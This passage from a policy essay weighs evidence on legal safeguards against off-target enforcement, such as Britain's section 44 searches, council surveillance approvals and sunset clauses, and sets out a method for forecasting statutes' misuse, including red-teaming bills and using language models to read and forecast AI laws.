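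Some users clearly benefit. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had deleted an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. The reviewers agreed with the complaint, and the picture was back by March. But User Rights found that TikTok handled content as it recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. There is also no evidence yet that platforms make fewer mistakes because outsiders can overrule them.

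The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to decide, so it is little help against a fake image that spreads in hours. It also judges posts by the platforms' own rules and leaves claims of illegality to others, so its figures are almost no help in measuring removals that a statute caused. Appeals can still work in victims' favour, since reviewers disagreed with the platform in 70% of the cases where it had left up a post reported as hate speech.

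### Britain's searches without suspicion

Appeals correct a decision after it has harmed someone. Lawmakers can also withdraw the power to make such decisions, as Britain did with section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000.

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let police search anyone in a designated area without any reason to suspect them. JUSTICE's *Stop and search under the Terrorism Act 2000* explains that Parliament meant it as a short-term measure for exceptional cases, such as a bomb threat against St Paul's Cathedral. Police designated the whole of Greater London and renewed the order month after month for years. Human Rights Watch's *Without Suspicion* counted almost 450,000 searches across the United Kingdom between April 2007 and April 2009, none of which led to a successful terrorism prosecution. The people searched included photographers, railway enthusiasts and children.

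In January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for two people whom police had searched near a protest at a London arms fair. That July the Home Secretary, Theresa May, restricted the anti-terrorism stop and search power. She told Parliament that officers would need "reasonable suspicion" and that she would confirm designations only where necessary (speech reproduced in Statewatch, *Section 44 anti-terrorism stop and search powers scrapped*).

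Police made 666 of these searches in Great Britain between July and September 2010, 98% fewer than in the same months of 2009, according to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2011). Use had already roughly halved, from 210,013 searches in 2008/09, according to Statewatch's *Police powers and procedures 2008/9 report*, to 101,248 the following year, also by Statewatch's count. May's decision therefore explains why searches nearly stopped within weeks, but not the earlier halving.

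Police could have moved the same searches to another power, most likely section 43, which allows officers to search someone they suspect of terrorism. London's police used that power 898 times in the year to September 2010, down from 1,929. Their total was under 200 in the year to March 2024, according to StopWatch's *Terrorism search powers*. This is strong evidence that the restriction worked and that officers did not simply relabel the searches. In India, police went on using Section 66A after judges had struck it down. The results probably differed because every British designation needed a minister's confirmation within 48 hours, so one person could stop them all.

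Ending section 44 searches appears to have weakened enforcement little. The searches led to 506 arrests in 2009/10, none of them for terrorism. Senior officers argued that the searches made plots harder to carry out, which arrest figures would not show. Parliament kept a replacement power for emergencies, which requires a senior officer to reasonably suspect that an attack will happen. According to UK government figures, forces in Great Britain first used it after the Parsons Green bombing in September 2017, making 128 searches and four arrests.

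### A magistrate's approval for council surveillance

Two safeguards on covert surveillance by English and Welsh councils took effect on the same day in November 2012. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 had given councils this power, which its supporters associated with serious crime. In 2008, Poole's council used it to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Part 2 of the explanatory notes to the reforming Act mentions concern about cases such as catchment checks and dog fouling.

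*Local authorities use of surveillance powers curbed* (UK government, 2012) sets out new rules under which councils need a magistrate's approval to use surveillance powers. The rules also limit covert surveillance to offences that carry at least six months in prison. The security minister, James Brokenshire, is quoted there as saying the powers "were never intended to be used for trivial matters". Selling alcohol or tobacco to children is exempt from the six-month threshold, because trading-standards officers rely on covert test purchases and the penalties are low.

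Judging by the raw numbers, the safeguards appear to have worked well. The campaign group Big Brother Watch found 8,575 council operations in two years, according to Statewatch's summary of its report. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner (2014) counted only 517 requests to magistrates in 2013–14. IPCO, which took over the commissioner's work, recorded 233 authorisations in the last nine months of 2017, and only 22% of councils had granted any.

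But much of the fall probably came before the rules. A later Big Brother Watch survey, reported in *One nation under surveillance*, found just over 9,600 uses in the three years from 2008 to 2011. If the surveys were comparable, the third year would account for only about a thousand of these, but the estimate is rough because the surveys covered different sets of councils. Covert surveillance by police also fell, from around 20,000 authorisations a year to about 6,000 over the decade to 2017, even though police did not need a magistrate's approval.

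The commissioner said the decline "may, or may not" have resulted from the new approval. Councils had also lost money and experienced staff, and a central government department had taken over much of the surveillance of suspected benefit cheats. Similarly, Illinois employers had already changed their habits by the time of the 2024 biometric amendment.

It is also hard to tell which rule limited mission creep. Magistrates turned down 26 of the 517 requests, about 5%. One approved surveillance that had already taken place, and another signed a form containing the details of a different case. The refusal rate leaves out any requests that officials may have decided not to make because they expected a refusal. But the crime threshold seems more likely to have stopped the dog-fouling cases, since those offences carry only a fine and magistrates could not approve surveillance for them.

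Some odd uses continued. IBTimes UK's *British local councils used Ripa to conduct mass surveillance on people* describes councils using surveillance to investigate barking dogs in Midlothian and pigeon feeding in Allerdale. Midlothian is in Scotland, where the English threshold did not apply. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* lists 206 council authorisations for covert surveillance that year, down from 309 in 2018. Councils' requests for phone and internet records rose from 212 in 2020 to 418 in 2024. Those requests go through a different approval system, so some investigators may have switched to them.

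Fewer operations also mean fewer investigations of real offences. Data Protector (2013), a privacy blog, reproduced a warning, apparently from another official watchdog, that rogue traders and illegal money lenders might escape investigation. Some councils also faced delays because nobody at the court knew the procedure, and the intelligence could be out of date by the time a magistrate read the file.

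### Prosecutors' consent

Some laws allow a charge only with a senior prosecutor's approval. In England, the Theatres Act 1968 ended state censorship of plays and required the Attorney General's consent for most obscenity prosecutions. In 1980 the campaigner Mary Whitehouse wanted to prosecute the National Theatre over a simulated rape in *The Romans in Britain*, but the Attorney General refused consent. She avoided the requirement by bringing a private prosecution against the director under the Sexual Offences Act 1956, which had no such rule for the offence she chose. The case collapsed at trial in 1982.

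RICO allows a rough comparison of cases with and without an approval requirement. Federal prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department in Washington before they file a racketeering charge, but private plaintiffs can sue without it. Most of the law's spillover onto ordinary businesses came from private suits. That fits the idea that approval screens out weak cases, but criminal charges also require much stronger proof than civil suits, and triple damages encourage plaintiffs who would have sued anyway to add a RICO claim.

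There appears to be no proper before-and-after study of rules that require an official's consent to prosecute, so there is almost no evidence on whether they limit mission creep. Such a rule also leaves the decision to one official, often a politician, who may refuse a strong case against an ally. The victim then has little recourse, since these rules are often meant partly to block private prosecutions.

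### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress put one on Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act. Section 215 let the FBI get a secret court's order for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of nearly every phone call in the United States. Congress renewed the section several times during the collection, which many members knew little about until Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013.

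By the time Section 215 was due to expire again in June 2015, the public knew that the NSA was using it to collect phone records in bulk. It lapsed for about a day before Congress revived it in a narrower form. Phone companies now kept the records, and the government had to request those connected to a particular person or number. The NSA had only 40 targets in 2017 but still received 534 million call records, because the law also covered the targets' contacts and those contacts' contacts. It closed the programme in 2019 after technical errors. A government privacy board later found that the programme had cost about $100 million and produced very little that investigators didn't already have.

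Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it. The law went back to a 1998 version that covers a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms, but agents could still use the old power in investigations that had already begun. Official reports for 2025 still have a section on business-records orders, including the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies.

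The sunset helped produce the 2015 reform, along with the uproar over Snowden's documents and a federal appeals court's ruling that May that the bulk collection was unlawful. Opponents of reform usually win by doing nothing, but the expiry date meant they would lose the power if Congress didn't act.

Without new information, legislatures can renew temporary laws out of habit. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people in November 1974. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for 26 years. The Terrorism Act 2000, which contained section 44, then replaced it permanently.

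Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act falls between these cases. It lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, and the FBI used to search those messages heavily for information about Americans. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, lists 119,383 such searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. When Congress renewed the power in April 2024, it banned most searches that sought only evidence of ordinary crime. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* attributes much of the 2024 drop to the renewal law.

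But the number had already halved in 2023, before the law passed. The FBI had tightened its own rules after embarrassing court opinions, when Section 702 was due to expire and renewing it needed votes. The deadline may have changed the bureau's behaviour before Congress did anything, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the embarrassment.

Guariglia's *The 702 Ultimatum* (EFF, 2026) criticizes Congress for spending months postponing the next expiry instead of requiring a warrant for these searches. The power lapsed on June 12, 2026, for reasons that had little to do with surveillance. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass, while ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes bipartisan opposition to a temporary extension.

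The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). That figure measures use and doesn't show what agencies could have learned by other means. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) explains that the immediate effect of a lapse is also disputed. The statute lets year-long court approvals already in force run their course. An AI harm statute might have no such transition period, and victims of fake images could lose their remedy because legislators disagreed about something else. The evidence for sunset clauses is mixed, and they seem to work best when someone has recently shown how officials use the power.

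### Reporting what officials and platforms do

Reporting rules are supposed to supply that information regularly, without a leak. FOSTA required the GAO's 2021 review, but Brookings says the review arrived to "little fanfare" on Capitol Hill. Members of Congress, who were then proposing dozens of further changes to Section 230, hardly mentioned the review. Platforms' reports under Germany's Network Enforcement Act were more useful because they let researchers test the prediction that the law would lead to mass deletion, though the reports left out posts that platforms removed under their own rules.

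Reporting is a strong source of evidence, and almost every number in the British examples comes from a body that had to publish it. The evidence that reporting by itself restrains anyone is mixed, since officials may face no consequences for publishing a bad figure.

The Take It Down Act requires no reports, so Pfefferkorn, writing in Techdirt, has asked platforms to volunteer figures by the end of 2026. She wants the number of rejected requests and restored images, the average time to removal, the number of different people who asked, and the names of companies that send requests on others' behalf. These figures would show whether a few senders account for most requests, as one woman did in the sample of Google image complaints. She also asks how platforms count a picture that falls under several laws, such as a teenager's nude selfie, which could be an intimate image, child abuse material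 and the subject of a copyright claim.

Publishing totals does victims little harm as long as the figures don't identify anyone, though a small site with three removal requests a year might have to round its numbers. The greater risk is that only companies with good numbers will publish voluntarily. Pfefferkorn doubts that a platform would publish its average removal time if it were over 48 hours.

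The grades below are for how well each safeguard limits off-target use.

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state requirement | Private lawsuits, broad wording | Strong for lawsuits: trafficking claims fail where plaintiffs must prove actual knowledge | Craigslist closed its personal ads although FOSTA's crime required intent |
| Narrow elements and exceptions | Broad wording | Strong for surviving in court (*Austin*, *Casillas*), absent for everyday charging | Vermont's privacy element left a victim without a case |
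| Counter-notice | Removal incentives | Mixed: it restores material for the few who send one | Most users never respond |
| Penalty for false complaints | Removal incentives | Absent: doubtful notices remained common | *Lenz* took eleven years and ended in a settlement |
| Outside appeals | Removal incentives | Mixed: reviewers overturned 52% of the removals they could examine | Platforms withhold files, and Meta rarely complies |
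| Withdrawing a power to act without suspicion | Official discretion | Strong: section 44 searches fell 98% and section 43 searches fell too | May's restriction came only after hundreds of thousands of searches |
| Magistrate's approval and crime threshold | Official discretion | Mixed: council surveillance fell sharply, but partly before 2012 | Some magistrates approved defective requests |
| Prosecutor's consent | Official discretion | Close to absent | Whitehouse used a different statute |
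| Sunset clause | Official discretion, growth of powers | Mixed: Congress ended bulk phone collection in 2015, after a leak | Britain renewed a "temporary" Act for 26 years |
| Mandatory reporting | All routes, by exposing them | Strong as a source of data, mixed as a restraint | Congress ignored the FOSTA review |

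## How to forecast a statute's off-target uses

The GAO's review of FOSTA reached Congress three years after the vote. By then, the lawful services that closed had already lost their users. A forecast can reach legislators in time to change the wording. A useful forecast must state which conduct is at risk, from whom, by what date and with what probability, because a warning that a law "could be abused" applies to nearly every law and can never turn out wrong.

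Suppose a state wants to stop criminals who clone a person's voice with AI and then phone the person's relatives to ask for money. Its bill forbids anyone to knowingly share an AI-made imitation of a real person's voice without consent, in a way likely to cause harm. Prosecutors can bring charges, the attorney general can sue, and anyone whose voice has been copied can claim $1,000 per recording.

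### Listing the conduct and the enforcers

The forecaster starts by comparing what a prosecutor would have to prove with what the sponsors describe in their speeches. The sponsors talk about fraud that frightens grandparents, but the text requires only a recording, a real person, no consent and likely harm. The forecaster then lists uses that fit the text but involve no fraud, such as a comedian's imitation of the governor, a union's parody of its employer, or a teenager's fake clip of a teacher singing.

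For each item, the forecaster asks whether the wording gives a judge a reason to exclude it from the statute. In *Yates*, the justices could read "tangible object" narrowly because of the words beside it. Nothing in the voice bill limits "harm", which could include embarrassment, so all three items stay on the list. If the bill required an attempt to obtain money, all three would drop off.

A second list covers the people who could use the law and what each would gain. Someone who dislikes a parody could get $1,000 and have the clip taken down. An attorney general could get publicity, and a prosecutor could get an easy case, since the comedian's name is on the clip. The list should also include hosting companies, which cannot sue under the bill but will receive complaints and can delete a clip at almost no cost.

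People who know the affected trade should check both lists. Sex workers foresaw how FOSTA would affect client screening because they knew which websites they used for it.

### Starting from past laws

The lists show what could happen. To estimate how likely it is, the forecaster needs a reference class, meaning a set of past laws similar enough to the new one to supply a starting probability. Suppose there are eight earlier laws with loose definitions and private lawsuits, and that somebody used six of them off target within five years. The raw rate is 75%, but with so few cases a better estimate is:

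*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of past laws and *k* the number that went off target. Six of eight gives 7/10, or 70%. The formula, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in effect adds one imaginary law that went off target and one that did not. The adjustment matters most at the extremes. If none of the eight laws had gone off target, the raw rate would be an implausible 0%, and the formula would give 10%. If 60 of 80 laws had gone off target, the two methods would differ by less than a percentage point.

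Eight laws are weak evidence. If the forecaster had no other information, there would be a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 45% and 90%.

Some evidence suggests that a crude base rate can beat a close reading of the text. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether 99 bills would pass. A rule that looked only at whether a bill was federal scored 0.86, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the bill's text scored 0.80, and adding a dated record of earlier events raised its score to 0.89. Whether a bill passes is a simpler question than how a statute is later used, but the result is a good reason to start with the base rate for the statute's class and then adjust for its text.

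Choosing the class of similar laws is the hardest judgement in the procedure. Laws against impersonation, laws with fixed damages and state laws about AI would each give a different starting figure for the voice bill. The forecaster should choose two or three classes before looking up the outcomes, then report the spread. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep redefining "similar" until they get the number they expected.

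The event also needs a threshold. Officials who use a law thousands of times will almost certainly use it off-target at least once, so a legislator learns very little from a forecast that this will happen. A threshold of ten off-target cases, or a tenth of all cases, would be more informative.

### The laws that nobody remembers

The eight laws in the example are probably a biased sample. A lawyer asked for comparable statutes will think of RICO, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and FOSTA, which are famous largely because of their side effects, and will overlook laws that worked without attracting attention or that nobody used.

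Selective memory can greatly inflate the base rate. Suppose a legislature created 100 offences and officials used 20 of them off target. If lawyers remember 15 of those 20 but only four of the other 80, the rate among the offences they remember is 15 out of 19, or 79%, compared with a true rate of 20%.

The remedy is to sample from a list compiled without regard to how the laws turned out, such as every offence a legislature created in one year or every state's version of the same law. The states' intimate-image laws are a ready-made list, including those that drew little attention. The forecaster draws laws from the list at random, fixes the number of years to examine, and searches court records, audits and local news for each law.

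A law may have no known off-target uses because nobody has looked for them. S.K.'s case would have stayed in a juvenile court file if she had not appealed. The forecaster should therefore count laws with no usable records separately. Suppose a sample of 40 laws includes six with documented off-target use, 24 with good records and no sign of it, and ten with no usable records. The rate is then between 15% (6 of 40) and 40% (16 of 40).

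Hindsight causes a similar problem when people test the method on old statutes. It also often affects research on software that predicts court decisions. According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), most of these studies use judgments that courts published after deciding the case, so the software may be recognising a result instead of forecasting it. A fair test on an old statute would use only the bill, the hearings and the press coverage from before the vote.

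### Adjusting for safeguards and combining routes

If the sponsors amend the voice bill to require an intent to deceive, the forecaster can convert the 70% to odds of 7 to 3 and adjust those. If the amendment halves the odds, they become 3.5 to 3, or about 54%. The size of the adjustment should depend on the evidence that the safeguard works, so an untested one should barely change the number. If most of the eight past laws already required intent, the 70% already reflects that requirement, and adjusting again would count it twice.

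A safeguard often works against one kind of enforcer but not another. For example, FOSTA's intent requirement did not stop Craigslist from closing its personal ads. It is therefore also worth estimating the chance of each kind of enforcement separately. For the voice bill, the forecaster might estimate a 30% chance of off-target private lawsuits, a 20% chance of off-target criminal charges, and a 10% chance of an off-target inquiry by the attorney general.

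If the three routes are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.504, so the chance of at least one is about 50%. If the two less likely routes happen only when the private lawsuits do, the chance is 30%. If no two routes ever happen together, it is the sum of the three, 60%. A forecaster who doesn't know how the routes are related can say only that the chance is between 30% and 60%. The same loose word makes all three routes possible, so they probably tend to happen together, which would put the chance somewhat below 50%.

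The reference class provides a useful check on this range. The adjusted figure of 54% falls inside the range, but the original 70% does not. A forecaster who believed both the range and the 70% figure would have to find the mistake, which might be a missing route.

### Writing questions that somebody can settle

Supporters and critics of the voice law would disagree about whether it had been misused even if they agreed on every fact, so a forecaster should ask about something countable, such as "Between January 1, 2028 and December 31, 2030, will plaintiffs file at least ten claims under the act in which the complaint alleges no attempt to obtain money or personal information?" The forecaster should also specify which court database to use, who will count the claims, and how the question will be resolved if the legislature repeals the law early.

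Withdrawals are fairly easy to write questions about. The forecaster can list 15 voice-generation services in advance and ask whether any will block the state's residents and publicly blame the law. Over-removal is harder, because someone would have to send test complaints to measure the rate of wrongful deletions.

Measuring a chilling effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the law. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) made such estimates for five rule changes in the fact-checking programme of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Like Penney with Wikipedia traffic, they projected earlier activity forward, and they counted a rise or fall only if the result differed from the projection by more than 20%. Using four measures of activity over two periods for each rule change gave 40 questions. A forecaster could apply the same method to the number of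 parody clips people post.

The set should also include questions about the law's intended target, such as how many voice-cloning fraudsters prosecutors will convict. Ten unwelcome lawsuits may be acceptable if the law also leads to a hundred convictions, but not if it leads to none.

When the dates arrive, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score. For one question the score is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

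The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from answering 70% and 0.30 from exaggerating to 100%, and lower is better. This matters in legislative fights, where both sides gain attention by sounding certain.

A forecaster can get a low score without skill. If two of ten events happened, a person who answered 20% every time would score 0.16 without reading any of the bills. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each forecaster with a base rate that ignores what the questions say. A forecaster of statutes should have to beat the same kind of benchmark over many statutes, because one loose definition can decide several questions at once.

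### Red-teaming a bill

AI companies red-team their systems by attacking them on purpose to find out how someone could misuse them. In 2024, Neil Chilson, a lawyer, computer scientist and former senior FTC official, proposed doing the same to legislation. His essay *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, published in Out of Control, used California's SB 1047 as the test case. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have required them to write safety protocols and verify that they were complying.

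In Chilson's first scenario, set in 2030, a security company's faulty software update disables millions of computers in California, causes $400 million in damage and stops a patient's home dialysis machine. A subcontractor had used a large AI model to check the code. An ambitious prosecutor goes after the model's famous developer instead of the security company, which did not build the model, or the subcontractor, which has little money.

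The damage is below $500 million, so the prosecutor turns to a clause covering other grave harms of "comparable severity". The developer has already filed its safety paperwork with the state, which investigators can search for mistakes. The prosecutor then uses the accident as the main evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care.

In the second scenario, officials who want to slow AI down don't wait for an accident. They open an investigation as soon as a developer submits its safety protocol, and ask a court to halt work until the investigation ends. They might also issue guidance that reasonable care rules out releasing a model openly, or rewrite the threshold that decides which models the law covers. An earlier draft made developers certify that their model was safe before training it, which Chilson thought officials could have read as a requirement to wait for approval. The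 later draft only required developers to "transmit" their protocols, which made that reading harder.

This is a thorough version of the two lists, and the dollar threshold shows why they are useful. Few readers would notice that "comparable severity" could undo a $500 million limit until they imagined someone with a reason to get around it. But Chilson opposed the bill from the start, and the essay's conclusion that prosecutors would pursue developers "no matter the underlying facts" is too strong.

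Supporters of the bill replied, in Chilson's account, that a law requiring reasonable care would lead to cases only against unreasonable companies. A stronger reply is that worst-case readings don't account for courts and budgets. A judge would have to accept that $400 million is comparable to $500 million, and that a code-checking tool materially contributed to the failure. Only a judge could order a halt to development. The state would also have to use lawyers who could be working on other cases to sue a company able to pay for years of litigation.

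The reply is convincing about a hostile regulator's most drastic steps but less convincing about investigations, because companies often settle before a judge is involved. Regulators' small budgets also do little to protect famous companies, which officials prefer to pursue.

Putting a probability on each step would let people check this argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an accident within ten years, a 50% chance that a covered model played a part, a 50% chance that the state sues under this law, and a 40% chance that a court agrees. The chance that all four happen is 2%. If the developer would settle before a ruling, the last step drops out and the chance is 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how each added detail can make a story seem more convincing while making it less likely.

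Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody can score either scenario. Chilson's more ordinary predictions, including a three-to-six-month delay in releasing the most advanced models, were easier to test. A better exercise would have supporters write the replies and both sides assign a probability to each step before the vote.

### How past predictions turned out

Few people made dated, numerical predictions about earlier internet laws, so any assessment of past forecasts has to rely on arguments made at the time. FOSTA and Germany's NetzDG are two of the best-documented cases.

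| Law | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FOSTA | Sex workers: they would lose ways to screen clients | Largely true, though nobody measured the law's own effect well |
| FOSTA | Critics: services would drop lawful features | True of Craigslist's personal ads |
| FOSTA | Critics: some services would stop moderating, to avoid knowing about crimes | No clear example |
| FOSTA | Supporters: prosecutors would use it against trafficking sites | One case of the aggravated offence by March 2021 |
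| FOSTA | Supporters: victims could sue websites | Courts required actual knowledge, and the claim against Reddit failed |
| NetzDG | Critics: platforms would delete most reported posts | False in the first reports, which showed 11% to 27% |
| NetzDG | Critics: other governments would copy it | Partly true, since several cited it |
| NetzDG | Government: about 25,000 complaints a year to its enforcement office | Roughly 700 in 2018 |

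The most accurate predictions were specific and came from people close to the activity. Critics' broader forecasts were less accurate. FOSTA's supporters and the German government both greatly overestimated how much people would use the new powers.

Early claims of success need the same scrutiny. A few months after FOSTA passed, its House sponsor, Ann Wagner, said the law had shut down nearly 90% of the online sex-trafficking trade. Fact-checkers at the *Washington Post* pointed out that the drop in ads followed the seizure of Backpage, not the law, and that ad numbers had since recovered considerably.

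Economists have compared forecasts with results more systematically for environmental and workplace rules. In a 2000 paper, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson examined 28 rules, most of them American. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated the cost of only three. Their estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often about right. Much of the error came from overestimating how much the rules would achieve, which suggests that regulators overestimated the benefits too.

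Harrington's later review of 61 federal rules found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with little overall bias in the ratio between them. This is a reason to scale down large predictions from either side. But the studies measured direct compliance costs and benefits, not use against unintended targets. They also covered only rules that had been evaluated afterward, which are unlikely to be a random sample.

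Dickinson goes further, arguing that forecasts of technology are too unreliable to legislate on. That argument is also a reason to doubt confident predictions that a law will do damage, since they depend on the same unknown technology. Forecasts of off-target use are less vulnerable to this problem because they depend heavily on what prosecutors, plaintiffs and platforms gain from a law, which changes more slowly than technology does.

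### Language models as a source of scenarios

Language models can help think of scenarios, read the statute's text and estimate probabilities. The oldest evidence is on scenarios. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), GPT-4 wrote short stories about harm from AI in the news media, set in the United States in 2029. It then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires labels on some AI-made content, were in force. Then 234 people rated 117 pairs of stories on five-point scales.

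The raters gave the original stories an average severity of 3.66, and the rewritten ones scored 0.38 lower. They found both versions about equally plausible. The rating for one harm, media fatigue, rose slightly under the law, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to think about.

The method has serious gaps as a way to forecast off-target use. The ratings measure people's opinions of a story rather than a law's effects. Most of the stories also assumed that officials would enforce the law effectively, but off-target use happens when they do not. GPT-4 failed to produce usable stories about harms to freedom of expression, which critics of such laws worry about most.

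Barnett and colleagues got a wider range by giving the model a list of 50 specific harms. When they asked only for stories about well-being, nine out of ten were about mental harm. Allaham and Diakopoulos found in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) that GPT-4 missed kinds of harm that smaller models trained on news articles produced. Newer models have replaced all of these, but it still makes sense to give a model the list of routes and ask for scenarios under each. Training on the news would widen the range but would favour notorious cases.

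A forecaster might also ask a model to play the hostile prosecutor, though this may work better for generating ideas than for making estimates. In tests on older models, Le and colleagues found that one prompt covering every affected group gave more accurate predictions of who would gain or lose than separate agents that each played one group. Adding 16 past examples improved the predictions in eight of nine set-ups.

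### Language models as readers of statutes

Finding the conduct that a statute covers by accident takes patient reading. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers plant serious flaws in real statutes. In one, small changes to the definitions excluded much of the conduct that the law was meant to forbid. The best of six AI models found 10% of the flaws. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is an early baseline and doesn't show what current models can do.

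*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a different approach, a prototype that simulates many possible transactions under tax rules written as computer code and looks for ones that avoid tax. The main obstacle was getting language models to translate the law into code accurately. Tax rules consist largely of numbers and conditions, but applying an AI harm statute can depend on what a jury thinks "harm" means, which no program can simulate.

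A model's reading of an ambiguous term should not count as a prediction of what a court will decide. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, 2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein repeated experiments that others had offered as evidence that models could help judges interpret texts. One concerned a prenuptial agreement under which the length of a marriage depended on when a spouse filed for divorce, and the wife had filed twice. An OpenAI model had favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later version favoured the first by more than 2 to 1.

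Changing a few words in the sentence reversed the answer again. When Grimmelmann and colleagues posed the question as multiple choice, GPT-3.5 chose option A about 91% of the time, regardless of which filing was listed as option A. The tests used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that even a consistent answer would need some proof that it measures what the words mean to people.

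A forecaster has an easier task than a judge because the forecaster only has to find readings that an enforcer might try. Putting the question to several models in varied wording can produce a list of possible readings. How often a reading appears is not its probability, though, because seven answers in ten may favour the broad reading as a result of the order of the options.

### Language models as forecasters

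AI systems have quickly become better at general forecasting. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests (lower is better). By July 2026, several AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar sites.

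Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections are sound. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and it acknowledges that this baseline becomes less reliable over time. On the contest site Metaculus, AI systems were close to the crowd's forecast in May 2026 but well behind professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

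The objection that matters most for statutes is that forecasting systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Hardly anybody bets on how many claims plaintiffs will file under a state voice-cloning law, so a system that is good at using market prices would have none to use.

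Better evidence comes from a task with no market forecasts to copy. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans for economic studies and asked them to predict the results. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much the outcome normally varies), compared with 0.082 when the average result of the other studies was used as the prediction. The models were also fairly good at identifying which of their predictions were uncertain.

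Nearly all of those studies were randomised trials, in which researchers decide who receives the treatment and write down in advance what they will measure. Enforcement depends on which cases officials and lawyers choose, and no law comes with a plan for those choices. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer plans. Fan and colleagues' Weibo study is closer to regulation. They found that models could partly predict whether activity would rise or fall after a rule change, but simulations built with those models matched the daily course of events poorly.

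No one appears to have published a test of how well models forecast off-target uses of statutes. A legislature could start one with little effort by asking models, and a bill's supporters and critics, to forecast the same questions with set resolution dates before the vote. The models' forecasts would be especially useful because the outcomes could not be in their training data.

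## Drafting choices in current AI statutes

Until somebody runs that test, a forecaster can apply the procedure by hand. The probability ranges below are the author's judgements and cover the period to the end of 2028 unless another date is given. Where past laws provide a starting figure, the estimate is that figure adjusted for the statute's wording, enforcers and safeguards.

### Election deepfakes

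Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote. A few days before a Slovak election in 2023, a fake recording appeared to capture a candidate discussing how to rig it. The best reason for a special law covering the last weeks of a campaign is that a correction seldom reaches everyone before the polls open.

Minnesota passed a law against election deepfakes in 2023. It covers a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows something the subject never said or did. Sharing one is a crime if it happens near an election, without the subject's consent, and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The usual maximum is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, but aggravated cases can bring five years. Prosecutors, the person depicted and an injured candidate can ask a court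 for an order against whoever shared it.

In 2024 legislators narrowed the law and increased its penalties. A sharer must now know that the item is a deepfake or recklessly ignore the possibility, whereas before it was enough that they should have known. But a candidate convicted under the law now forfeits the nomination or office, which gives the losing side a strong reason to press for charges. The intent requirement does little to protect satirists, who usually do want to influence the election, so they have to rely on the realism test.

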